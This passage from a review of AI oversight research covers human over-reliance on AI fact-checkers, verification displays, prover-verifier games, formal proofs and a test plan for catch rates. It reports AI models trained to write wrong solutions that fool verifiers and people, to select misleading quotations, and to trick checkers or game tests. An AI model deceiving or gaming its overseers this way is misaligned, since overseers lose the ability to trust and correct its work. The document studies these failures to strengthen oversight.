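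Debate prevented over-reliance but didn't help. People may have ignored it because it contained twice as much text as any other condition. Jain and colleagues also hadn't trained the fact-checker to argue for both sides, so a better debate might help.

Quotations leave the conclusion to the overseer, and in this study the overseer could be sure that they came from the web page. This provides a small degree of soundness, because the fact-checker could not make an invented quotation appear, whatever it wrote. But the fact-checker still chose which quotations to show, and a set of genuine quotations can support a false claim if it leaves out the one that refutes it. The researchers warned participants that the evidence could mislead. They had not trained the fact-checker to win these participants' approval, and a fact-checker trained that way might learn to select quotations that persuade.

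In a further round, 264 people worked with search results and quotations, and the researchers again combined their majority verdicts with the fact-checker's. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, higher than for either people or the fact-checker alone. Part of the two-point gain over the first combination may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on.

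The published percentages imply that the combination left roughly 168 errors, about 125 of them in sentences where the fact-checker was confident and no person checked. These errors matter most if a model is trained against this system, because falsehoods that the fact-checker confidently accepts would receive full approval.

When Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison with more experienced raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the hard sentences, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with its verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. Help that suits beginners may therefore need to change or be removed as overseers become more skilled.

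### Judging first and checking on a display

Another way to limit over-reliance is to have people answer before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studies designs of this kind, which it calls cognitive forcing. Zhang and colleagues report that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did.

A first answer also lets researchers measure how often people abandon a right answer for the model's wrong one, and how often they replace a wrong answer with the model's right one. But it protects people only if they know enough to do more than guess, because they have little reason to defend a guess. In the experiment on law, medicine and Lojban described earlier, participants gave probabilities before they questioned the model, and most still moved towards its answer when it was wrong.

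Better displays can make checking easier for people who do try. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to each check ten solutions to school maths problems, saying whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong. One group read ordinary text. The others used interactive displays that kept the problem in view, gave each quantity its own colour and presented the steps as text, code or a diagram.

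| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group did. The second column is better evidence, since the solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would find the faulty one only 14–25% of the time. The paper reports identical overall test results for accuracy, location and response time, probably because of a copying error, but its separate comparisons with plain text support the gains in accuracy and location.

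Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about completeness. The displays might also have made students quicker to reject correct work. The researchers controlled how the displays presented each solution. If a model designed its own display, colours and diagrams could become surface cues too, and a neat diagram might leave out the quantity that exposes the mistake.

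### Training models to write explanations that others can check

Developers can also change the explanations themselves. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained OpenAI models on school arithmetic problems with known answers. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions written before the training.

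The researchers then trained a small verifier model to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger prover model to convince it. The prover received the most reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when in its "helpful" role, and for incorrect ones that did when in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far.

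Repeated rounds of training should gradually reduce the verifier's reliance on surface cues. Suppose the first verifier gives higher scores to solutions with numbered steps. The sneaky prover will learn to number its steps, and the next verifier, trained on those wrong solutions, will learn to give numbering little weight. After many rounds, the verifier should rely only on features that the sneaky prover cannot copy, ideally sound reasoning.

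The method doesn't always make the verifier more robust. Under one reward scheme, the verifier did not become consistently harder for the sneaky prover to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the prover's two roles had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without assessing the reasoning. The verifier's size also mattered. Training was unstable when the verifier's initial training had used a ten-thousandth of the computing power used for the prover's, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

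Under the best scheme, attackers needed more training to fool each successive verifier. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, although the model had become much more accurate. The whole pattern can't be explained by lenient contractors scoring better when more solutions are right, because the model trained only for correctness was right even more often and contractors judged its solutions less accurately.

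With the sneaky prover, however, contractors became less accurate from round to round, though this result comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. If it holds, the training made honest solutions easier to confirm but also taught the model to write wrong ones that people are less likely to catch. A developer would release only the helpful version, but soundness concerns what a model could write, and people became worse at catching the worst case. The evidence for the verifier's soundness is also limited, because the researchers tested it against only a few kinds of attack.

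The training also reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that Kirchner and colleagues' model got about 60% of the arithmetic problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. They propose having one model solve the problem and a second, the "translator", rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. In their experiment with small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in the older way.

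The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. About 43% of the answers were wrong, and the translator had to write solutions that ended in those wrong answers. During training, such a solution lost some reward if it convinced the verifier more than the translator's other attempts did on average, but it lost more if it convinced the verifier less. The translator therefore had no clear incentive to leave the mistake visible, and Kim and Lee describe its role in these cases as tricking the verifier. Like Kirchner and colleagues' method, this one requires known answers. A translated solution is an argument for the answer and may not describe how the solver reached it.

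### Proofs that a machine checks

For some claims, a program called a proof checker can test whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. The proof's tone and length don't affect the result, and users don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Ramos and colleagues used a proof checker to confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Proof checkers can also help with arguments in ordinary language. Jiang and colleagues proposed a method in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2023) in which a computer turns an informal proof into smaller formal claims that a proof checker can test exactly. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the formal theorem may not match the original claim.

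The overseer therefore still has to judge whether the proof establishes the right thing. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size does not justify treating the program as secure on larger inputs. The specification, the formal statement of what the proof establishes, may also omit a requirement that everyone took for granted. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

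The guarantees that Zhang and colleagues prove for human checks have the same limit, since they apply to the claim as formalised. When a machine checks the proof, people have less to read, but they need to read what remains carefully. If a model writes both the specification and the proof, and explains the specification in fluent prose, overseers may accept the explanation because of its tone.

### Work without a formal check

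No one has proved that any protocol for open-ended work is safe from exploitation. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees apply only when a claim is definitely true or false and the checks on it have a known chance of exposing an error. They exclude creative work, contested judgements and questions for which the evidence is unavailable. Much of what overseers assess, such as whether a research plan is sensible or an AI agent has behaved honestly, falls partly or wholly outside these limits.

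Even experts may disagree about what counts as an error. Specialists reviewed arguments by OpenAI models sentence by sentence for one part of the *FindTheFlaws* data. For 16–23% of the sentences, depending on the subject, they disagreed about whether there was a problem. Completeness and soundness have no clear meaning for those sentences, because there is no agreed correct verdict.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another freely, without the checks that their theory requires. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, counting only cases where Sonnet never changed its answer. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted 6% of its defences, or 9% when they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence against a weaker model.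 But on the harder questions of a test called Humanity's Last Exam, the questioning did not usefully separate right answers from wrong ones, as Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier did better on the harder test, where Gemini accepted 74% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones. A stronger verifier may have helped, but the prover was different too. These are average results against particular models, so they can't establish soundness.

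### A test plan

Without a proof, developers have to measure how overseers perform and keep measuring as the model changes. The earlier experiments suggest what these measurements should include, and researchers have tried most of those elements separately.

The first requirement is to report the catch rate and the deference baseline along with accuracy. Researchers can calculate both from any experiment that records how often people accept right and wrong answers. They should also report how often people reject right answers, because a display or critic that only makes people suspicious will also raise the catch rate. In Zhou and colleagues' study, rejecting everything would have been the better baseline.

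Researchers also need errors whose location they know. The *FindTheFlaws* collection covers medicine, science, mathematics, coding, law and Lojban. Experts reviewed or rewrote flawed solutions to 191 graduate-level science questions so that the solutions might deceive a non-expert with time to search the internet. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes each assessing a model's answer to a medical question. The researchers set aside 97 of the 319 medical questions because neither clinician had agreed with the answer key.

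Overseers should have to say where an error is, as well as whether there is one. The conference version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on both tasks. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling right science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the flaw. The hardest cases were arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict for bad reasons, so an overseer who judged only the conclusion would have accepted all of them. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these cases. The human experts' answers matched the reference explanation in only 26%, partly because experts often disagreed about what the problem was.

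The next two parts of the test are to rewrite an explanation's style while keeping its steps, and to plant a false step while keeping its style. Researchers have tried versions of both. Trouche and colleagues kept an argument's wording but changed the question. Lim and colleagues planted single mistakes in otherwise unchanged solutions, and Zhu and colleagues rewrote the style of justifications for AI raters. A full test would make both changes to the same explanations and show them to people who had not been told to look for errors.

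Finally, researchers should repeat the test after each round of training. Kirchner and colleagues did this for arithmetic, using contractors, and Wen and colleagues tested people before and after training for approval. Neither study also changed style and reasoning separately. Doing both, as proposed here, would show whether a falling catch rate came from cues losing their validity or from flaws becoming harder to find.

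To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 30%, researchers would need verdicts on about 93 planted errors in each round of testing, and more if each person judged several. They would also have to update the errors as the model changes, because mistakes that experts planted a year ago may be easier to spot than the ones a newly trained model makes. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using their sneaky prover's subtle mistakes to train AI critics, and a sneaky version of each new model could also supply errors for this test. The developer would have to keep the results out of training, or the model might learn to satisfy the test as it had learned to satisfy the overseers.
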